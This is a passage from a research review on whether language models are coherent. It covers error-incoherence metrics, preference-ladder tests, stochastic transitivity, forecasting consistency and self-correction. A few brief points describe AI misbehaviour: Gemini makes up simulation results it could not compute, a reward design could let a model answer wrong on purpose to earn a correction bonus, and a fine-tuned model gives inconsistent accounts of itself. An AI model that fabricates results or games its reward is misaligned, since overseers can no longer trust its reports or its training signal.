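*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found another problem in the multiple-choice results for open-weight models. On each attempt, the model gives one letter, which counts as a probability of almost 1 for that option and almost 0 for the others. The geometric mean then puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. If *m* is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and *g* is the share that give the correct one, a question's error-incoherence is roughly (1 − m)/(1 − g). When the most common answer is correct, *m* equals *g*, so error-incoherence is close to 1 however rarely the model errs.

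Graham and colleagues ran the original team's code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options.

| Nine answers to one question | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, the rest split three and two between the wrong options | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that spreads its answers evenly over all three options.

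The problem remains when the ratio covers many questions. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time to five of them and gets the other five right eight times out of ten. It makes 60 errors, 10 of which differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.17. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time to one question and gets the other nine right nine times out of ten. It makes 19 errors, 9 of which differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.47. The larger model departs from its usual answers less often but scores almost three times as high.

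To see whether this mattered in practice, Graham and colleagues returned to the original data and applied four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They found the same on GPQA. So larger models in these families varied less even on the questions where error-incoherence seemed to rise.

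This criticism doesn't explain the result about reasoning length. Error-incoherence tends to rise with accuracy, but it also rose on the questions models reasoned about for longer, where they were less accurate. Hägele and colleagues also found that variance itself increased with reasoning length, and faster than bias did. It is therefore reasonable to reject the idea that larger models vary more while still accepting that models vary more on tasks that take them longer.

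An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so progress on hard tasks can make an agent less consistent for a while. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. The score falls from 1 to 0 as the success rate rises from zero to 50%, then climbs to 0.64 when the success rate reaches 90%. Across 15 models, the researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability, which also includes robustness and the ability to predict failure.

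### Wrong answers that agree

Other studies compare a model's wrong answers only with each other, and these answers become more alike with reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, the probability of a match rose from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger model. The effect persisted when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both conditions.

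Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled 20 model answers to each question and examined the questions on which the majority answer was wrong. The wrong answers often converged on a single option, and did so more in larger models and in models built for reasoning. Sampling more answers wouldn't help on such questions, because the same wrong answer would still win the majority vote.

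These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Suppose a model answers a question correctly six times out of ten and gives the same wrong answer the other four times. Its wrong answers are identical, but its error-incoherence is close to 1 because its most common answer is correct. Althoubi also compares reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compare longer reasoning with shorter. Still, if "failing less consistently" means that a model's mistakes differ more from one another, these studies suggest that more capable systems fail more consistently.

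The balance between bias and variance can also shift while model size stays the same. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), models predicted how people in particular groups would judge something. Post-training cut the variance of their predictions by roughly a factor of ten but generally increased their bias. Post-training can therefore make a model's errors more consistent while making its average answer worse.

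### Variation is not a conflict between preferences

A model's answers can vary between attempts without its preferences conflicting. If it chooses a parrot over a bicycle 60% of the time, a bicycle over a holiday 60% of the time and a parrot over a holiday 70% of the time, its average choices still rank the parrot first, the bicycle second and the holiday third. Another model might choose the parrot over the bicycle, the bicycle over the holiday and the holiday over the parrot on every attempt, so its preferences conflict even though its answers never change. Averaging many attempts would steady the first model's answers but would not remove the second model's preference cycle.

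Error-incoherence can't detect such a cycle, because it applies only to questions with a correct answer. Evidence that failures become more erratic therefore doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have fewer cycles. It is also weak evidence about self-repair, since an agent could remove every conflict among its preferences and still make random errors when acting on them.

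Some variation isn't a fault, because a coherent model may give different answers when it is indifferent or when the question has several reasonable readings, as Graham and colleagues point out. To exclude both explanations, they wrote 175 questions, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so the result doesn't prove that the models are coherent.

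The test did find such contradictions in models fine-tuned on narrow material. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions, and gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. The original GPT-4.1 gave the same account all 20 times. Two other versions, trained on politically slanted answers about economics, also became less consistent, but mixing ordinary examples into their training data restored their consistency to the original model's level.

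## Whether measured preferences and beliefs hold together under stricter tests

The models that Graham and colleagues tested almost never took openly incompatible positions, and Mazeika and colleagues found few preference cycles in capable models. Both tests could miss smaller inconsistencies. For example, a utility function that fits a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes may not predict what the model chooses when one of those outcomes gets slightly better.

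### Seven versions of the same outcome

Suppose a model prefers an excellent generator to a decent one, and the decent one to a bicycle. It should then prefer the excellent generator to the bicycle. If it chooses the bicycle, its preferences form a cycle.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test on this idea. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each, three worse than the original and three better. The seven versions form a ladder on which only one property is supposed to change. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. The researchers kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 put all seven versions in the intended order and picked the better version in at least 95% of paired choices. They also dropped ladders where it repeatedly found that the steps changed something else, which left 100.

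The models then chose between every rung and each of 30 other outcomes, making each choice 20 times, ten in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, one per rung, and each model produced 3,000 curves. A coherent model's win rate should never fall as the rung improves, a condition called strict monotonicity. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 satisfy it. If the fifth rate were 0.48, below the fourth, the whole curve would fail.

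Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. On average, 59.5% of curves passed, with rates ranging from 10.1% for the GLM-4.5 base model to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models chose directly between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Because the models agree about which rung is better, the researchers conclude that the failures are contradictions within the models' own preferences.

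### What the test rewards

The 97% figure is based on single choices, while a curve counts toward the 59.5% only if all six of its steps go the right way. A model that got each step right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass on only about 61% of curves (0.92⁶).

The models' direct choices score much lower if a single mistake fails the whole ladder. By that standard, the models passed 817 of 1,500 ladders, or 54%. This standard is harsh too, because each ladder involves 42 choices, but the result suggests that much of the gap between knowing the order of the rungs and using it comes from the scoring. A gap remains for some models, such as GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which made no mistakes on 70 of the 100 ladders but had only 41.3% of its curves pass.

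Strict monotonicity also favours decisive models. A flat curve rightly passes, because an outcome may be better or worse than all seven rungs, but it gives the model no chance to get the order wrong. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, yet only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. A less decisive model whose win rate climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 can fail because of one dip of a percentage point.

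Ajayi and colleagues report other measures that are less sensitive to small dips. One is the share of curves with a significant upward trend. Another, R², measures how closely the win rates fit a curve that only rises or only falls, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also fitted a formula to 80% of each ladder's comparisons and used it to predict the choices in the rest. They scored the predictions by the probability that the formula rates a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column of the table shows how much this score fell when they shuffled the rungs. Arrows go from the result with reasoning off to the result with reasoning on.

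| Model | Strict monotonicity | Upward trend | R² | Predictive value of the rungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 0.853 → 0.928 | 0.239 → 0.264 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 0.932 → 0.962 | 0.258 → 0.249 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 0.880 → 0.914 | 0.184 → 0.222 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 0.957 → 0.955 | 0.244 → 0.259 |
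| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | 87.4% | 0.964 | 0.202 |

### Size, reasoning and post-training

Among the GPT-5.4 models, strict monotonicity rises from Nano to Mini but falls for Standard, the largest. Mini also has a higher R² than Standard and more predictable choices, and it stays ahead when both models reason. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this. Small models from other companies also did well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% and Ministral 3B 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning.

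Size does seem to help with the direct choices. Nano, Mini and Standard made no mistakes on 24, 56 and 70 ladders respectively without reasoning, and on 64, 79 and 85 with it. Ministral 3B had only 12 ladders without mistakes. Larger models are better at telling which of two similar outcomes is preferable, but they don't always apply that order more consistently when comparing the outcomes with something else. This counts against the claim that every kind of consistency grows with size, but it is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that cycles among unrelated outcomes become rarer as models grow.

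The benefit of reasoning is less certain than the jump from 25.3% to 58.2% suggests. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised strict monotonicity and R² but reduced the share of curves with an upward trend by about ten percentage points. Part of the improvement probably comes from flatter curves. With reasoning, the rungs predicted Nano's and Standard's choices better, but Mini's slightly worse. The increase in ladders without mistakes is better evidence that reasoning helped these models.

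Outside the GPT-5.4 family, the gains are small or absent. Strict monotonicity rose from 76.0% to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 and from 71.9% to 74.0% for Nemotron 3 Super, but fell for GLM-4.5. GLM's other measures hardly changed, so its fall may consist mostly of small dips. But the number of ladders GLM completed without mistakes also fell, from 63 to 49, and Nemotron's fell from 47 to 20. The researchers limited GPT-5.4's output to 150 or 200 tokens, so these results don't show what longer reasoning would do.

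The largest difference is between GLM-4.5 before and after post-training, 10.1% against 79.5%, but it holds up least well. By the other measures, the base model already follows the ladders. More of its curves trend upward than the post-trained model's, and its R² is slightly higher. An appendix to the study describes the base model's trend as going the wrong way, but the trend test counts only upward trends, and 87.4% of the base model's curves passed it.

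The difference in scoring is a better explanation. The researchers had the post-trained models answer "A" or "B" at a setting that makes a model always give its most probable answer. Ten repetitions in the same order should therefore nearly always agree, so win rates should mostly be 0, 0.5 or 1. Neighbouring rungs often tie, and ties count as a pass. The researchers scored the base model from its probabilities for the two answers. If they used these numbers directly, exact ties would be rare, and a fall from 0.61 to 0.60 would make the curve fail.

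Post-training may still have made GLM's choices more orderly. The rungs predicted its choices somewhat better afterwards, although decisive choices are also easier to predict. A strong and consistent reward can remove a base model's preference cycles, but this comparison doesn't show that it did so here.

Ajayi and colleagues also argue that the failures can't be general noise because they vary by subject. Without reasoning, the average score was 68% on ladders about life and species but only 38% on those about personal freedom, and it was nearly as low on religion. They suggest that the models reproduce human disagreements in their training data. That is plausible, but there was only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

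### Whether one ordering is enough

The dips could still come from noise around a single ordering. A condition called strong stochastic transitivity tests a simple version of this idea. Suppose a model picks a parrot over a bicycle 80% of the time and the bicycle over a holiday 70% of the time. If each option has a fixed place in one ordering, and independent noise of the same kind affects them all, then the parrot is further from the holiday than from the bicycle, so the model should pick the parrot over the holiday at least 80% of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, it should do so 91% of the time.

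In general, whenever P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least one half, the condition requires

P(x, z) ≥ max[P(x, y), P(y, z)],

where P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y. If the parrot beats the holiday only 60% of the time, the model still has no cycle, but this preference is 20 percentage points weaker than the condition allows.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied the condition to seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks, judging which of two cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers used four versions of the instructions and showed every pair in both orders. They then simulated the choices that one noisy ordering would produce.

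The real choices violated the condition more than the simulated ones, even in separate analyses of each wording and order. The average excess ranged from almost nothing to about nine percentage points, depending on the model and the task. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

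Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several consistent orderings and answers from a different one on different occasions. They compare this to a parliament. For example, a model could make each choice by picking at random one of the three people's rankings of the parrot, the bicycle and the holiday described earlier. For each pair, it would choose the majority's favorite two times out of three, so its preferences would form the same cycle as the majority's.

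To test the proposal, the researchers fitted up to five orderings to each model's choices, plus some random choice. They calculated an effective number of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering accounts for everything. On the moral dilemmas, it was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 1.93 for Gemma 3 12B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The last figure is doubtful, because the method became less reliable on simulated data with five orderings. On the jokes, however, the newer and larger Gemma was less unified than the smaller one, at 3.12 compared with 1.00. In most cases, several orderings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as one did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

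Different orderings do not necessarily represent different values, because some models also had several orderings for questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, while Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Knowing more about cities should remove it, but no fact would settle which of two moral orderings to keep.

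Their test also does not rule out a single ordering with a different kind of noise. Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each outcome its own variance, which allows violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose the parrot, bicycle and holiday have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The first two have a variance of 0.25, but the holiday has a variance of 9, perhaps because its description is vague. The parrot then beats the bicycle 92% of the time, the bicycle beats the holiday 63% of the time, and the parrot beats the holiday 74% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that last figure to be at least 92%, so these choices violate it even though the mean utilities have a single ordering.

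Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas violated the condition, even though the researchers' own method fitted them with one ordering. Something other than a mixture must have caused those violations, and uneven noise is a plausible cause. The study therefore rules out the common assumption of one ordering with the same noise for every option, but it does not rule out every account based on a single ordering.

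### One moral ranking or several

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of account on the same choices. Five models, all without reasoning, judged which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty, giving 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used existing scenarios at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read each model's probabilities for the two answers directly, so random sampling could not add noise.

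One ranking with errors fits a set if the more probable choice in every pair agrees with that ranking. A mixture of rankings has to satisfy a different condition. For any three options,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1,

and with seven options it must satisfy further conditions as well. The table shows that choices can meet either condition without meeting the other.

| Parrot over bicycle | Bicycle over holiday | Parrot over holiday | One ranking with errors | Mixture of rankings |
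|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | Half the time | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 2/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time | Doesn't fit | Fits |

No mixture of rankings can produce the top row. If every ranking in the mixture puts the parrot above the bicycle and the bicycle above the holiday, then every ranking also puts the parrot above the holiday. Choosing at random among the three people's rankings produces the bottom row. No single ranking fits that row, because the more probable choices form a cycle.

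A single ranking, allowing for errors, fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and a mixture fitted 13. The single ranking did much better than chance, since random choices would agree with some ranking only 0.24% of the time (seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings, but 21 choices can go 2,097,152 ways). However, the model chose in line with one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

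The rankings were also unstable. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking or which choices violated it. At one level of severity, Grok ranked a violation of physical care as the worst of the seven, but as only the sixth-worst when the researchers reversed every pair. A model can thus have transitive preferences when the acts appear in one order and very different preferences when they are swapped.

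Wasson and colleagues see little evidence that the models sample from several rankings. This seems to conflict with Chawla and colleagues' conclusion, but the two studies define a mixture of rankings differently. Wasson and colleagues' definition doesn't allow for errors, while Chawla and colleagues add random choice to each ranking. A model that switches between rankings and also makes mistakes could fail Wasson and colleagues' stricter test. Chawla and colleagues' mixture has no term for the wording or order of the question, so some of their rankings may be effects of the prompt.

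Averaging makes the models look more coherent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models satisfied both conditions, and all four ranked physical care as the most serious concern and loyalty as the least. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the 12 sets. The agreement about physical care and loyalty may be weak evidence of the models' values, because people had rated the physical-care violations as more severe at every level.

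Mazeika and colleagues also pooled many answers, so their results are better evidence of a tendency across prompts than of a preference ordering that determines each choice.

### Forecasts made together and apart

Stated probabilities allow a more direct comparison between separate conversations and a single one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about related events, sometimes in separate chats and sometimes one after another in the same chat. They checked whether the answers followed three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, a more demanding version of an event can't be more probable than a less demanding one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. They tested each rule with ten scenarios based on forecasting questions about politics, markets and similar subjects. These are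 some of the answers from separate chats.

| Model | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75%: 80% |
| Gemma 4 31B | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict before 2027: 20% | A death toll of four figures: 10% |

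In separate chats, nearly every model broke nearly every rule in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma. They also fell substantially for Qwen 2.5 32B, the only one of the three that doesn't reason before answering.

These rates exaggerate the problem in separate chats, because the researchers counted any difference, however small, as a violation and sampled the answers with some randomness. A model whose answers vary between 50% and 55% will often break a rule by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Gemini's two figures on Taiwan, which add up to 123%. Andrews and Sarkar found the same contrast between joint and separate questions with a model whose answers hardly varied, so chance can't fully explain it.

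Reasoning helps models stay coherent as evidence accumulates in a conversation. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and gave the models the exact probabilities needed to identify a protein from experiments. Without reasoning, the models' conclusions soon stopped following Bayes' theorem. In an example with four proteins, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning gave the leading candidate a probability of 0.643, when the correct figure was 0.967. With reasoning, it wrote out the calculation and got the correct figure.

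In a second task, the models played twenty questions, trying to identify an animal. The researchers compared each model's conclusions with those implied by its own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning made the two agree more closely, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The models could also describe the right method without being able to carry it out. In a version of the protein task that has no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided to run a simulation, but it couldn't run code, so it made up the results. Once the researchers let it use Python, its answers came close to the correct ones. Better coherence here came from doing the calculation, in text or in code, without any change to the model's weights.

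### The model or the conversation

Filbry and colleagues suggest that models give conflicting answers in separate conversations because no common set of beliefs persists between them, not because the models can't apply the rules of probability. The results from single chats support the view that models can apply these rules. A model must have learned in training that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, since the conversation doesn't state the rule. But it can follow the rule by adjusting each new answer to fit its earlier answers, without having had a definite belief beforehand.

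Gemini's forecasts about a blockade of Taiwan show how a model's answers could be coherent within each conversation but inconsistent between conversations. If Gemini is first asked for the probability of a blockade and answers 35%, it should then give 65% for no blockade. If it is first asked for the probability of no blockade and answers 88%, it should then give 12% for a blockade. The two conversations would differ by 23 percentage points on the probability of a blockade. A model with one underlying set of beliefs would give roughly the same probabilities whichever question came first. Researchers could test this by varying the first question and comparing the completed sets of answers.

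The ladder study has the opposite limitation. It made each choice a separate request, so a model that preferred the decent generator to the bicycle had no record of that choice when asked about the excellent generator. Some of the failures might disappear if each request included the earlier choices. That would show that the model can make its choices fit together, but its preferences across separate conversations would be no more coherent.

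A model's beliefs can also shift within a conversation that contains no new evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked models to answer the same multiple-choice question over and over in a single response, and tracked their probabilities for each option. If the model's beliefs are coherent, its present probability for an option should equal the average of its probabilities after the next answer. (Mathematicians call this the martingale property.)

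Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 50%. After answering A, it raises this to 80%, and after answering anything else, it lowers it to 20%. The average is still 50%. If it lowered the probability only to 40%, the average would be 60%, so the model would become more confident in A on average with no input except its own answers.

The main example was Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about its own uncertainty, and that the model has a coherent belief that it can't reach immediately. They could reduce the drift by asking the question several times in the ordinary way and putting those answers into the prompt.

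The accuracy results cast doubt on whether the settled belief is the model's real one. Llama got 78.0% of the commonsense questions right when it answered once in the ordinary way. Without the added answers, the probabilities that Kim and colleagues estimated from the repeated sequences gave an accuracy of only 50.0%. With five added answers, accuracy returned to 78.0%. The same model can therefore settle on different beliefs depending on the prompt, and a stable belief can be less accurate than the model's first answer. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that stable probabilities need not match how often the answers are right.

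These studies find real coherence within a conversation, but it depends on text that disappears when the conversation ends. Kim and colleagues made some of it last by fine-tuning the models so that their early probabilities matched their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift without any added answers. The models produced the settled probabilities used as the target, but the researchers decided to penalize the drift and changed the weights.

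## Whether models find and correct their own errors

A model can reread its earlier answers in a conversation and revise them. Researchers have studied this kind of self-correction mostly on questions with known answers, where they can count how many mistakes the revision fixes and how many it introduces.

### When a second look helps

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *b* the chance that revision spoils a right answer, and *f* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Accuracy after revision is

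a − ab + (1 − a)f,

so revision helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab. Take a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, with b = 0.05 and f = 0.15. Revision fixes 3 of its 20 wrong answers but spoils 4 of its 80 right ones, and its accuracy falls to 79%.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that self-correction breaks even only if f is at least a/(1 − a) times b, where a is the model's initial accuracy, f is the share of its wrong answers that it fixes, and b is the share of its right answers that it makes wrong. The ratio a/(1 − a) rises steeply as the model becomes more accurate.

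| Accuracy before revision | Accuracy after, with b = 0.05 and f = 0.15 | Ratio of f to b needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 79% | 4 |
| 90% | 87% | 9 |
| 95% | 91% | 19 |

If a model with 95% accuracy spoils more than one right answer in 19, it will lose accuracy even if it fixes every mistake.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counts the answers that 29 open-weight models fixed and spoiled when they had to reconsider without new information. Two results show the effect of initial accuracy. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, Llama 3.1 70B also fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2% because it had far more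 right answers to lose.

Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. The wording of the instruction also mattered when Zhang asked 11 models, in five different ways, to reconsider the same yes-or-no answers. All five requests lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful ones mainly led the models to abandon correct answers.

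A better model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to fix. Li (2025) calls this the accuracy-correction paradox in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. According to the summary of this finding in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), weaker models fix a larger share of their mistakes, while stronger models' mistakes are more deep-seated. This is plausible, since the easy mistakes disappear first as models improve, but it doesn't always hold. In Zhang's mathematics tests, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning started at about 80% accuracy and fixed 48% of its mistakes, a higher rate than that of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

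### Knowing which answers are wrong

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues argued that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In one of their tests, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 mathematics problems, but only 183 after reconsidering its answers. Reitich points out that these totals don't show exactly how many right answers it changed to wrong ones. The number could be anywhere from 8 to 17, depending on how many of its nine original mistakes it fixed. When the researchers used the answer key to make it revise only its wrong answers, it reached 195, so it fixed exactly four of the nine mistakes.

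Tyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models were poor at finding the mistake in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once told where it was. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, found that models located errors more easily when they wrote their reasoning as separate steps. The researchers had eight models identify the first wrong step and start again from the step before it. When an answer key showed which solutions were wrong, this procedure improved accuracy by 20–40%.

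The results were much worse when the models had to judge their own answers. They flagged about a third of their right answers as wrong. Revision made 10.9% of right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of wrong ones. At those rates, revision would raise accuracy only for a model that started below about 36%. Revising only when all nine of a model's verdicts on an answer were negative made revision rarer, but it still made 6.0% of right answers wrong and corrected only 3.5% of wrong ones.

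Revision usually improved accuracy once the researchers added a rule for restoring the original answer. The program restored it if the model called the answer wrong but couldn't point to a wrong step, or if the model used up its attempts without reaching an answer it accepted.

These models could often fix an answer known to be wrong, but they couldn't reliably identify which answers were wrong. This is a problem for the view that capable agents repair themselves, because an agent has to detect an inconsistency before it can repair it.

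### How training produces checking

Ordinary post-training gives a model little practice at correcting its own mistakes. The people who write or choose its example answers prefer polished ones, so the model rarely sees someone make a mistake, notice it and start again. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in collections of training examples. The median example contained none in five ordinary collections and 170 in a large collection of answers written by reasoning models.

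Reasoning training can teach a model to correct its own errors because it scores only the end of an attempt. For example, a model might make 16 attempts at a problem and reach the right answer in four, including one where it made a false start, wrote "Wait" and recalculated. All four earn the same reward, so training makes everything in them more likely, including the decision to go back. If attempts that go back after a false start succeed more often than those that continue, going back will become more common. DeepSeek-AI's model could therefore learn to check its work even though nobody rewarded checking directly.

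Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train correction directly, as Aviral Kumar and colleagues did in 2024. Rewarding only the last answer has a weakness, since a model can earn the full reward by getting its first answer right and repeating it. One remedy is a bonus for improvement. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and let the total reward be

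r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

If α is 0.5, the reward is 2 for two right answers, 1.5 for a fixed mistake, 0.5 for a spoiled answer and 0 for two wrong answers. Fixing a mistake therefore raises the reward by 1.5 and spoiling a right answer lowers it by 1.5, whereas without the bonus each would change it by 1. However, if α is above 1, a model gets the highest reward by deliberately getting its first answer wrong and then correcting it, unless something else in training prevents this.

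Tsui tested whether a lack of practice explains why models leave their own mistakes uncorrected. The test placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The blind spot is the proportional drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's answer rather than the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Fourteen models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%, so they often knew enough to correct the error but did not.

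Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections reduced it by 76.0%. More than 98% of these examples came from subjects other than mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Qwen3-32B allows a closer comparison because it can run with or without extended reasoning using the same weights. When its own text contained an error, the model reached the right answer in 4.5% of tests without reasoning and 89.4% with it, so its checking depended on the mode in which it was run.

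These figures overstate the blind spot in ordinary use, because researchers had inserted most of the errors. When Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them when the errors were presented as someone else's. Every answer in the tests also contained an error, so the tests measured how often a model fixes a wrong answer but not how often it makes a right one wrong. A model that treated everything it wrote as wrong could therefore have scored well.

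### Changes of course during reasoning

A "Wait" in the middle of a chain of reasoning looks like the discovery of an error, but it may not lead to a better answer. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, gave small Qwen and Llama models reasoning training and collected more than a million of their attempts at mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o marked the attempts in which a model dropped one strategy for another. The results for mathematics were:

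| Model | Attempts with a change of strategy | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Changes of strategy were rare, did not become more common with training, and usually accompanied wrong answers. Attempts with a change of strategy were less accurate partly because models change strategy more often on harder problems. When the researchers compared the smallest model's attempts at the same problem, the accuracy gap in mathematics shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy did harm, because a model has more reason to change when an attempt is already going badly. Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer attempts at the same question vary more may have a similar explanation.

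The study also provides limited evidence about strong reasoning models. The researchers trained their own models for at most 1,000 steps, and the smallest improved only from 31% to 35% in mathematics. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, but they report two very different rates for how often it changed strategy, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

A deliberate second attempt was more useful. The researchers gave the smallest model each problem again with an instruction to reconsider, and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. These numbers would have been about equal if the model had answered afresh with the same skill, so the instruction helped. But the model corrected only about 23% of its wrong answers, and it spoiled about the same percentage of its right ones. Its accuracy rose because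 it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with more than about 51% accuracy would have become less accurate.

### Asking reasoning models to revise again

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) compared 11 correction methods, most of them on seven sets of questions. Self-Refine, a widely used method in which a model criticizes and then rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing on the usual four-option version of the test, so the method may partly have repaired unusually poor first answers. On school mathematics, where the models started at 86.5%, the gain was 5.3 points. Another method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy on the same problems by 18.8 points when the models couldn't use outside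 tools and raised it by 3.4 points when they could. Models with reasoning training generally gained little from any further method, as would be expected if they already check their work before answering.

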